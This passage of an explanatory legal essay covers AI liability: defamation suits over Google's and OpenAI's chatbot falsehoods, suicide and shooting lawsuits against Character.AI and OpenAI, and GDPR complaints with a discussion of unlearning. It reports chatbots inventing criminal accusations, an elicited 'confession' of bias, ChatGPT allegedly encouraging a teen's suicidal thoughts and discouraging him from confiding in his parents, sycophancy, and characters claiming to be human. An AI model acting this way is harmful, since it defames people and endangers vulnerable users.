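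Google made a version of this argument when it objected that Starbuck's letters had gone to its legal department rather than to the engineers in charge of the AI. Adams was not convinced. She wrote that managing an AI system is a team effort and that the team might include the lawyers who deal with complaints about its answers. She left the question for discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath.

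The engineers' knowledge that the model often gets things wrong probably isn't enough to show reckless disregard, because a general error rate gives no reason to doubt any particular answer. But the rate depends on which answers one counts. Suppose a company tests a million answers about real people and finds that 2 per cent contain a serious falsehood. Of the million, 10,000 accuse someone of a crime without citing a real source, and 7,000 of those are false. (These figures are invented.) A manager who has seen only the first result can believe that a given answer is probably true. After seeing the second, the manager knows that an unsourced accusation is probably false, whoever it is about. Choosing to keep sending such accusations to users looks much more like reckless disregard, even if nobody at the company has read anything about Starbuck.

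American courts may or may not accept this reasoning, but it would at least give claimants a reason to ask for a company's test results, broken down by type of answer.

### What a complaint changes

A complaint gives somebody at the company specific knowledge of the problem. In December 2023, Starbuck found that Bard, Google's first chatbot of this kind, was linking him to a white supremacist, and he posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried and failed to help him, and that she had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer AI tool, Gemini, that month. Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 answers in the lawsuit came after those letters.

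PPC Land reported that Google publicly said the case mostly concerned Bard's hallucinations, which the company said it had dealt with in 2023. That does not fit the dates of the answers in the complaint. In court, Google argued that Starbuck had not said what was in his letters. Adams replied that it was possible that the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI's answers, and that those people could have corrected the problem but did nothing. She admitted that she did not know what the letters said.

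The contents of Starbuck's letters to Google could matter a great deal. A model writes a new text for every question, so a complaint about one falsehood gives no warning of a different one. Someone at Google who read a letter about invented sexual assaults would not learn from it that the AI would later describe a shooting. Starbuck's strongest claim may therefore concern one of the less shocking accusations, that he had been involved in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google's AI made this accusation on four days in August 2025. He had already sued Meta over the same false accusation by its chatbot, a case he later dropped, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). If his letters to Google mentioned the riot, someone there knew that the accusation was false before the AI repeated it.

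Google also objected that he had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams held that no law required him to do so at this stage, but he may have to answer the point at trial. A company cannot simply delete false information about one man from a model's weights, but it can block certain answers that contain his name or check whether the sources an answer cites exist. If Google had such tools and did not use them after the letters arrived, that would be better evidence of recklessness than the errors themselves.

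A case in Illinois raises the same question about AI Overviews. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the TV series *Black Bird*, says that the overviews described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. In May 2025 an overview cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, though he says the article contained no such claim. In September 2026 a federal judge let part of his case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint, filed in October, describes further false statements up to late September, long after he says he told Google about the error. If he can prove that the same accusation kept returning, he will avoid Starbuck's difficulty in connecting a complaint about one falsehood to the publication of another.

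### The chatbot's confession

Starbuck also says that Google's AI generated an apparent confession to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. The AI's output, he says, also included the claim that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

Google objected that he was asking the court to believe that its AI constantly lied about him but told the truth about itself. It also suggested that his questions had manipulated the AI into confessing. Adams refused to disregard either statement. She thought the AI might be able to examine its own programming, find that its makers had designed it to defame him, and report this accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery.

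Her ruling follows from the low standard at this stage, but the confession is very weak evidence. A chatbot has no special access to the reasons for its answers, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of its own arithmetic showed. This is a better objection than Google's, which is not quite right because a source that is often wrong can still be right occasionally. Training also doesn't give a chatbot a record of what executives intended. The training data does include many texts accusing Google of political bias, and a leading question could easily elicit an answer based on them.

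How much the confession proves depends on how likely the AI would be to give it if there were no such bias. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{bias}\mid\text{confession})}{P(\text{no bias}\mid\text{confession})}=\frac{P(\text{confession}\mid\text{bias})}{P(\text{confession}\mid\text{no bias})}\times\frac{P(\text{bias})}{P(\text{no bias})}$$

If the AI would generate a confession in 40 per cent of such conversations whether or not Google had built in a bias, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the confession doesn't change the odds. An expert could test this by asking the AI the same questions about left-wing activists and about people who don't exist. If it generates confessions of conspiracies against them just as often, a jury should ignore its confession about Starbuck.

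The figure of 2,843,917 users is just as doubtful, but Adams relied on it to infer that at least some of the 22 answers had reached other people. A statement is defamatory only if someone other than its victim receives it, and Starbuck had not named anyone who received any of the answers. Two people had asked him about accusations they had got from Google's AI, but he did not identify them. The figure's precision does not make it more credible, because a model can generate seven digits as easily as one. The AI could have retrieved the true number only if Google had given it access to records of other people's conversations. Those records, if Google kept them, would be much better evidence than the AI's output about them.

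A chatbot's confession deserves to be taken seriously only when the chatbot could be copying it from its system prompt. If the system prompt had contained an instruction about Starbuck, the model could have repeated it, as Grok may have done when it described its instructions about South Africa. Google could be required to produce the prompts it used in August 2025, which would show whether they contained such an instruction without relying on the chatbot's output.

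A company can be responsible for a statement without believing it, and holding Google responsible for its AI's statements does not make them true. Both points count against a cleverer argument for Starbuck, based on the Munich judgment, that if an AI's statements are Google's own, then its confession is Google's too.

### How OpenAI won in Georgia

Google relied heavily on *Walters v. OpenAI*, which OpenAI had won in Georgia on 19 May 2025. In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group. The real lawsuit did not involve him. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds.

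She held first that the answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position "could not have concluded that the challenged ChatGPT output communicated 'actual facts'" (quoted in Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period in question. He had also seen general warnings about errors, and he did not believe the accusation.

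Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. The comparison is a good reply to a general disclaimer, which appears beside true and false answers alike and doesn't help users tell which to doubt, but a poor one to a warning that the chatbot has not read the document it is summarising. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, welcomes the ruling because it gives companies an incentive to be open about their products' faults. That incentive will work badly if courts treat one standard sentence at the bottom of the screen as enough.

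In Delaware, Adams could not follow Cason on this point because she had no record of which warnings Google's users had seen. Delaware law also does not require anyone to have believed the accusation, though the two people who approached Starbuck seem to have taken the accusations seriously enough to ask him about them.

Cason's second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its model could hallucinate and still promoted it as a research tool. Cason found neither negligence nor actual malice, since Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that this answer would probably be false. Walters also did not rebut the testimony of OpenAI's expert. The legal scholar Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that Cason rejected the idea that a company is automatically liable for everything its model makes up. He thinks she also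 implied that taking steps against hallucinations always rules out actual malice. If she meant that, she went too far, because a company could work hard to reduce errors in general and still knowingly ignore a particular falsehood.

Starbuck's case is stronger on this point, at least as he alleges it. He says that he warned Google before the answers appeared and that the bias was deliberate. Walters gave no warning and did not allege deliberate bias.

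The third ground was harm. Walters admitted that he had lost nothing, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can recover punitive damages. Starbuck says he has received death threats and fears for his family's safety, and that the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another conservative commentator, has made his fears worse. Adams found this sufficient for now under the law of either Delaware or Tennessee, where Starbuck lives. The losses are more conventional in a Minnesota case brought by a solar company, LTL LED. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes how customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI falsely said that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. LTL LED is asking for more than 100 million dollars.

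Starbuck's success so far is weak evidence that he will win. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, which the judge denied in a one-page order with little explanation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*. He lost only after discovery, when the same judge could examine the evidence.

### Why opacity protects Google in Delaware but not in Munich

The publishers in Munich had to show that the overview had appeared, that it was about them and that it harmed their reputation. Google had to show that the damaging statements were true. Nobody needed to know why the model had produced them, and even a complete explanation of its computation would not have changed the outcome.

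Actual malice depends on what people knew, so it is harder to prove when a model's answers are harder to predict. Matthias's argument therefore has some force in Delaware, but only because the American test depends on the defendant's state of mind. Being unable to predict the model's answers did not help Google in Munich, and even made the injunction more necessary, because Google could not promise that the accusations would not reappear.

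Better tools for reading a model's weights would probably not help Starbuck much. If researchers traced the shooting story to a confusion with another man, they would have shown an innocent error, which helps Google. Their work would help him only if they found signs of deliberate bias, and he would still have to show who put it there. He is more likely to find what he needs in emails between Google's lawyers and engineers after 31 July 2025, which Google may have to hand over in discovery. If those emails show that nobody responsible for the AI read his letters, he could lose even if a jury found that all 22 statements were false and had seriously harmed him.

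## Lawsuits over deaths after chatbot conversations

Robby Starbuck has to find people at Google who knew that an accusation was false. Parents who sue a chatbot company over a child's death can avoid much of that search by claiming that the product's design was dangerous, because strict liability does not depend on what anyone knew. But a chatbot's words can contribute to a death only through what a person then does, so the parents, unlike Starbuck, may have to answer the company's claim that the person made that decision alone.

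### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users talk to chatbots that play characters, and he mostly chose ones from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew to his room and gave up basketball. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and suspected social media was contributing. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with one of the characters and died by suicide.

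Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier built a chatbot that Google declined to release. The main ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took Garcia's allegations as true, as judges do at this stage, and let nearly all her claims proceed. The case was then settled out of court, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*, so no judge or jury has decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death, and other courts are free to disagree with Conway.

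Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) include strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn users. They say ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and dissuaded him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies liability. According to Feedbagel's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*, the company argues, among other defences, that Adam broke its terms of use and that it is protected by Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for what other people post.

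The Raines' case is still pending. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered it coordinated with about a dozen similar suits so that the families can share the documents they obtain from OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation to last for years. The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits by eight more states in October.

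### How a design claim works

California's rule on defective designs comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A claimant can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. She can also win by showing that its design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. To decide this, jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, and whether a safer design was feasible and at what cost. The second route helps claimants against AI companies because it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the records.

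Neither route requires anyone to explain why the model wrote a particular sentence. Garcia complained that Character.AI did not check users' ages, although Sewell was 14. To connect that choice to his death, she would have had to show that a proper check would probably have kept him off the app or led to a safer version of it, and the model's weights have no bearing on that. She also objected to the characters' human mannerisms. They stammered, displayed the dots that appear when a person is typing, and often insisted they were real people. In September 2025, Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate and criticised chatbot memory "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

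In their complaint about warning signs, the Raines say OpenAI had a safer alternative. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI already had technology that stopped users from obtaining copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that it had no way to end a conversation. It could still argue that recognising a request for song lyrics is easier than judging whether a teenager is in danger, and that cutting off someone who has nobody else to talk to might do harm. A jury would have to weigh those arguments under the second part of the *Barker* test.

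All this assumes that a chatbot app is a product. American courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products, and they rejected such claims over violent video games and the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Conway separated the app from what its characters said. She relied partly on a Florida case about a driver allegedly distracted by the Lyft taxi app. That court treated the app as a product because the claim was about its design, not any idea it expressed. She likewise held that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

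That distinction works well for age checks, but she weakened it by adding that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Everything a chatbot writes results from its design, so a claimant could turn any complaint about words into a complaint about design. Tone is the hardest case because a stammer, for example, is part of the text. One possible test is whether the alleged defect depends on the subject of the conversation. A character that says it is human does so whatever the subject, so the statement looks more like a feature of the app than an idea expressed in it.

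### Free speech

Character Technologies' broadest defence was the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. The company cited earlier suits blaming suicides on *Dungeons & Dragons* and Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", and its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference", Courthouse News reports. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. AEI points out that the changes Garcia wanted made to the app would have affected all users.

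Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She thought the company's lawyers had named things that chatbots resemble without explaining the resemblance. She quoted an opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett on how social networks remove posts. Barrett reasoned that when people write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, it carries out their decision to exclude that message, but if they ask a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", perhaps no human being has made such a decision.

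FIRE, a free speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong to doubt that the output is speech. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that a model's output should not count as speech because no human intention lies behind it. That is a good answer to a company that claims to be the speaker, but it is less convincing against the argument that users may have a right to read a text whatever produced it.

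The defence is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could have foreseen what the model would write, because the more a company presents the output as its own expression, the more control over it the company seems to admit. Relying on the users' rights avoids that problem. But even if every generated sentence is protected speech, the Constitution doesn't necessarily protect a company's decision to omit age checks or ignore warnings from its own software.

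Section 230 is a weaker defence because it covers information that someone else provided. Although a chatbot company doesn't write the chatbot's replies itself, it builds and runs the system that does. A Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google about its AI Overviews, though under German law.

### Logs, warnings and tests

A chat log can record months of a person's thoughts, with the time of each message, which is far more than investigators of a suicide usually have. It also preserves the chatbot's exact replies.

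Both sides can use the logs. In December 2026 OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose perpetrator had used ChatGPT. It accused the claimants of quoting her conversations selectively, and said that ChatGPT had refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Those numbers suggest that the safeguards often worked. The families can reply that the company should have looked into a user whose requests were refused so often. A judge had just rejected a request to keep all the logs sealed, so the public may be able to check some of these claims.

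Automatic warnings are better evidence of what a company could have known. The Raines say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. The flags don't prove that an employee read the messages, but if nobody did, the Raines can argue that OpenAI was careless to build a warning system and have nobody respond to it. OpenAI also admitted, in a post on the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

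Claimants need a company's research and test results to show what it knew before release. Garcia relied on warnings by Google's researchers that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could show that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. She let Garcia sue Google both for helping Character Technologies and for supplying a component. In *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*, one of the suits over a shooting at Florida State University, the claimant alleges that OpenAI reduced its safety testing.

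Such records must cover the version of the model in use at the time. OpenAI's account of the flattering update to GPT-4o is unusually frank about the company's failures in testing, but the update came out on 24 April 2025, after Adam's death and a week after the Florida shooting, so it can't have contributed to either. Evidence about the earlier version would be more relevant. The widow of a man killed in the shooting alleges that people inside OpenAI warned in 2024 that GPT-4o's style was sycophantic and manipulative.

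### The user's own act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own decision, which broke the chain of causation from anyone else's earlier wrong. Under Florida law, a defendant who had no legal duty to prevent a suicide is not liable for it, and that duty usually requires custody of the person, as a hospital has of a patient. Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of Sewell. Conway still found a duty, because the company had created a foreseeable risk to the public by releasing the app and could control that risk. She did not rule on whether the suicide broke the chain of causation.

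The usual reply is that a person's act does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unattended can't excuse itself by saying that the patient acted freely. A chatbot company has much less control than a hospital, but if it treats self-harm as a known risk in its own policies and tests, it will struggle to argue that a suicide was unforeseeable. Foreseeability in negligence law depends on whether a reasonable company would have foreseen harm of that kind. That test can be met even if, as Matthias would object, the company could not have predicted the particular reply.

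OpenAI cites its terms of use to argue that the user misused the chatbot. Product law generally expects manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a rule against using a chatbot for self-harm shows that the company expected somebody to try. The defence is stronger if a user worked hard to get around a safeguard, because that may reduce the company's share of the blame even if it does not remove it.

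The hardest part of these cases is showing that the conversations contributed to the death. The claimant does not have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause, and a dangerous product can still harm someone who was already ill. California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but they usually can't find that it was if the same harm would have occurred without that conduct.

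Statistics alone may not be enough, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people in severe distress would die within a year if they never used a chatbot, and that 30 die if they do. If all ten additional deaths are due to the chatbot, the probability that it caused any particular one of the 30 is

$$\frac{30-20}{30}=\frac{1}{3}$$

Each family would then fail to show that the chatbot was more likely than not to blame, although it had caused ten deaths. On this evidence, a family could win only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. The real figures would also be very hard to find. Researchers cannot ethically give a risky chatbot to suicidal teenagers to see what happens, and comparing users with non-users is misleading if distress leads people to use chatbots more. (New European rules on product liability allow courts to presume causation in some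 difficult cases.)

Evidence about one person can be more convincing, which is why the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his parents is important. If the log shows that he was about to tell them, that ChatGPT advised him not to and that he then stayed silent, there was a particular moment when someone might have helped him.

One set of conversations can also raise separate questions about different acts. In another case, a ChatGPT user killed his mother and then himself. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that a lawsuit in a California state court is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while a federal one is about whether it contributed to his suicide. In April the judge in the federal case refused to pause it because he doubted that the state case would settle everything.

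### The shooting at Florida State University

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, including Tiru Chabba, who worked for a catering company. A student accused of the shooting has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, alleges that the student planned the attack with information from ChatGPT. She says that anyone who read all his conversations would have realised he was about to hurt people, and that ChatGPT either "failed to connect the dots" or had never been designed to. She argues it should have stopped answering and alerted a human.

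Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) replies that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral answers to questions that showed no obvious murderous intent. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also raised free speech as a defense, and Joshi answered in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

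OpenAI's position is stronger here than in the Raines' case, because a deliberate crime against others is further removed from its own conduct. Its terms of use don't help it, however, because Chabba never agreed to them. Since 1976, Florida has also allowed bystanders to sue over defective products if the manufacturer could have foreseen their injuries.

Much depends on whether the questions were alarming when read together. A student might ask when the student union is busiest because he wants to avoid a queue, but the same question is more alarming after several about mass shootings. A company that lets its chatbot draw on earlier conversations to be more helpful can't easily argue that it had to judge each message alone.

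Acting on such patterns would produce many false alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. Software that detects 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users will flag about 10,090 people, and more than 99 per cent of them will be innocent. These false alarms are a strong argument against automatically reporting every flagged user to the police, but a much weaker one against having staff read the flagged conversations. They are a weaker argument still against having the chatbot stop answering questions about an attack, because refusing requires less certainty and does an innocent user little harm.

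In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI told the court that it does not have the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist". That duty goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later killed her. The comparison with a therapist is fairly weak for a general-purpose chatbot but would be stronger for Character.AI, where one of the characters Sewell talked to was described as a "licensed CBT therapist".

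Prosecutors in Florida are also investigating whether OpenAI is criminally responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that they have reviewed the chat logs and subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on threats. OpenAI denies any responsibility for the shooting.

### Uncertainty about the model and about the person

The probability that a design leads to harm depends both on the replies it produces and on what the person does after reading them:

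$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{design})=\sum_{r}P(r\mid\text{design})\;P(\text{harm}\mid r)$$

Here $r$ stands for each possible reply, and $P(\text{harm}\mid r)$ is the probability that this particular person comes to harm, or harms others, after receiving it.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty in the first factor on the right, which is about the model. If OpenAI has kept the version that Adam used, an expert could give it his conversation up to a certain message and generate the next reply a thousand times, with and without a safeguard or the chatbot's memory. Mechanistic interpretability might help explain why the safeguards weaken in long conversations, and could show whether an engineer might have found the fault.

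This experiment works best for one reply at a time. If a safer design had produced a different answer in January, Adam might have written something else next or closed the app. The expert therefore can't rely on his later messages to continue the experiment, and would have to guess what he would have written.

The second factor is how the person would have responded, and even a complete explanation of the model would not make that less uncertain. An expert might show that a better safeguard would have made ChatGPT urge Adam to talk to his parents in 95 per cent of its replies instead of 40 per cent (also invented figures). A jury would still need evidence from his family, his friends and perhaps a psychiatrist to judge whether he would have followed that advice, as it would if he had been confiding in a person.

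## Privacy complaints about ChatGPT's false statements

The families suing OpenAI have to connect a conversation to a death. Someone in the EU who only wants ChatGPT to stop making false statements about them has an easier route in principle, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, and regulators can enforce these rights without proof of harm. But the rights suit files and databases, where a clerk can look up an entry and change it, and a language model's weights have no such entries.

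### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection regulator on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), he asked OpenAI to give him the data it held on him and to correct or erase the date. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing his name only by blocking everything else about him as well. It did not disclose what data it had used or where the data came from. noyb asked the regulator to investigate OpenAI, order it to comply and fine it.

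The second complaint was about a much worse falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime, but he does have three sons and come from Trondheim, where ChatGPT placed the murders. noyb (2025) asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the answer and "fine-tune" its model (train it further) until its statements about Holmen were accurate. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine. OpenAI had sent Holmen a template reply. It had since added web search to ChatGPT, which noyb conceded might make a repetition less likely.

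The correct details suggest that ChatGPT had learned something about Holmen's family, but they could be right by chance. Trondheim has about 4 per cent of Norway's population. If an invented family has, say, a 1 in 50 chance of including exactly three sons, ChatGPT would get both details right about once in 1,250 attempts. But if it invented families for a million people, about 800 would find the same two details correct, and those are the people most likely to be alarmed. A search of the training data for Holmen's name might show which explanation is correct.

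### Rights that presume a record

Suppose a bank has the wrong birthday in a customer's file. Under the GDPR's right of access, she can demand a copy of the file and any available information about where the data came from. The principle of accuracy requires the bank to take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data without delay, and she can demand a correction under her right to rectification. She can also have the data erased in some circumstances, such as when the bank no longer needs it. The bank starts by finding her file, whichever right she uses.

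A model's weights may not contain one specific wrong date to overwrite, since the model may give a different date each time it is asked, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday.

In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train any model, and later complained to the Dutch regulator. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over the case. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) sets out OpenAI's answer. The company said its training data had no index for looking people up. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about the person, and it found no trace of this person's address. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The complainant had objected that access was still too difficult but did not reply to the Commission's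 last letter, so the Commission recorded the complaint as settled, which is not a ruling that OpenAI's answer was adequate.

OpenAI gave Canadian regulators a fuller account. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI tells people with common names only whether the name appears in its training data, because it can't tell which passages are about them and might disclose a stranger's details. The worry about disclosure is reasonable, and an index that sorted every passage by person would also be more dangerous to hold than the unsorted text.

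The missing index is partly a choice, however. OLMoTrace finds exact phrases in a huge training set within seconds, so a company could build a tool to search its training data for a rare name like Holmen's. The Canadian federal regulator was rather lenient with OpenAI on this point, reasoning that information the company cannot link to one individual may not be that individual's personal information. That makes sense for a common name in an old forum post, but as a general rule it would let a company reduce its duties by keeping its data disorganized.

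Even a perfect search would find no source for an accusation the model invented. Some lawyers also ask whether an invented statement is personal data at all. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen, 2026) argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. This test favours Holmen, since ChatGPT presented the murders as news, with a date, a place and a prison sentence. It also fits the purpose of the law, because a right to have false data corrected would be worthless if false data did not count as personal data.

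### Blocking, searching and retraining

When someone asks OpenAI for a correction, the company first checks whether the information relates to that person and whether ChatGPT produces it. It told the Canadian regulators that it may then try to fine-tune the model. If that fails, it adds the person's name or other details to a blocklist, and filters scan prompts and answers for those details.

Blocking doesn't change the model's weights. It suppresses true statements along with false ones, and presumably affects other people with the same name. But OpenAI said in the same investigation that it can now block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest available. Schrems needed this in 2024, when the company told him it was impossible. Regulators should therefore be wary of assuming that the technical limits a company describes are permanent.

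OpenAI can also prompt the model to search the web whenever a user asks about someone who has requested a correction. This should work well for a celebrity's birthday but is less promising for a private person, about whom there may be nothing to find. A search for Holmen would now mostly bring up news reports about the accusation, though these do say that it is false.

Training a new model without a document is the only sure way to remove the document's influence, but it is far too expensive to do for each request. OpenAI instead filters the data out of its next training run, so the old model keeps what it learned from the data until the company retires it. GPT-3.5 remained in use until July 2024 and GPT-4 until April 2025. Even retraining without a document may not remove the information in it. When Sindlinger and colleagues retrained a small model without the sentences that stated certain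 facts, it still got most of those facts right.

Removing data may make the problem worse when a statement is false. If OpenAI erased every mention of Schrems's real birthday, ChatGPT could not learn the right answer and might still guess. OpenAI would also have to train it to decline the question. Schrems asked OpenAI to rectify or erase the date, and either would have solved his problem if the date had been stored in a database.

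### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a finished model's weights to remove the effect of particular training data. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that unlearning is not currently feasible. Each training step builds on the earlier ones, so the influence of one document spreads through billions of weights, and the company has no record of which data changed which weights.

Researchers do have approximate methods. A common one continues the training with an unusual goal, which is to find weights $\theta$ that minimise

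$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the model's loss on ordinary text, which should stay low. The second is its loss on the text it should forget, and the minus sign rewards the model for predicting that text badly. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the model retains the text, and if it is too large, the model loses unrelated abilities.

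Another approach uses influence estimates to calculate how the weights would have differed without a document, then adjusts them by that amount. This can leave some of the document's effect behind. In the earlier example of a model trained on 2, 4 and 9, removing the 9 this way would move the weight from 5 to 3.67 instead of 3, leaving a third of the 9's effect.

Model editing is more targeted, changing a limited set of weights so that the model gives a different answer about a particular fact. But the old answer can remain elsewhere in the model. In 2023 Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, then at the University of North Carolina, tried to recover facts that an editing method had supposedly deleted from an open model. In 38 per cent of attempts, the deleted fact was on their short list of guesses.

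None of this quite fits Holmen's complaint, because there was probably no document about the murders to unlearn. His request for fine-tuning is more sensible. OpenAI could train the model to answer that it doesn't know who he is, although a differently worded question might still produce the story. It would also be hard to prove that the fine-tuning had worked. If the model still made the accusation in one answer out of 1,000, an inspector who asked 100 times would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need about 3,000 answers, all without the accusation, to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000, and that result would apply only to the wording she had tested.

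### Do the weights contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain personal data, a person's rights might extend to the model as well as its answers. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection regulator said that a language model stores no personal data. It argued that training breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relations between them, which do not identify a particular person. On this view, people can demand corrections to what a chatbot writes about them, but their rights do not extend to its weights.

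The European Data Protection Board, which includes the EU's national regulators, disagreed that December. It said a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through prompts, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge each model separately. The Board also said regulators could order a company to erase a model it had developed unlawfully.

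The Board's test is better, because it depends on what people can get out of a model and not on how the model stores it. If a model reliably gives someone's correct home address when a user types her name, it makes little difference to her that the address is spread across billions of numbers. (The Munich court reasoned in much the same way about song lyrics in *GEMA v OpenAI*.)

Neither view fits invented statements well. The Board's test is about data from the training text, and Holmen's invented conviction was presumably never in that text. If ChatGPT told the same murder story every time, one could say that its weights contained a falsehood about him. If it invented a new biography on each attempt, the falsehood would not exist until ChatGPT wrote it. It would then be in the saved conversation, which OpenAI can find and delete, so one part of Holmen's request is technically easy.

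### Two pending complaints and a Canadian finding

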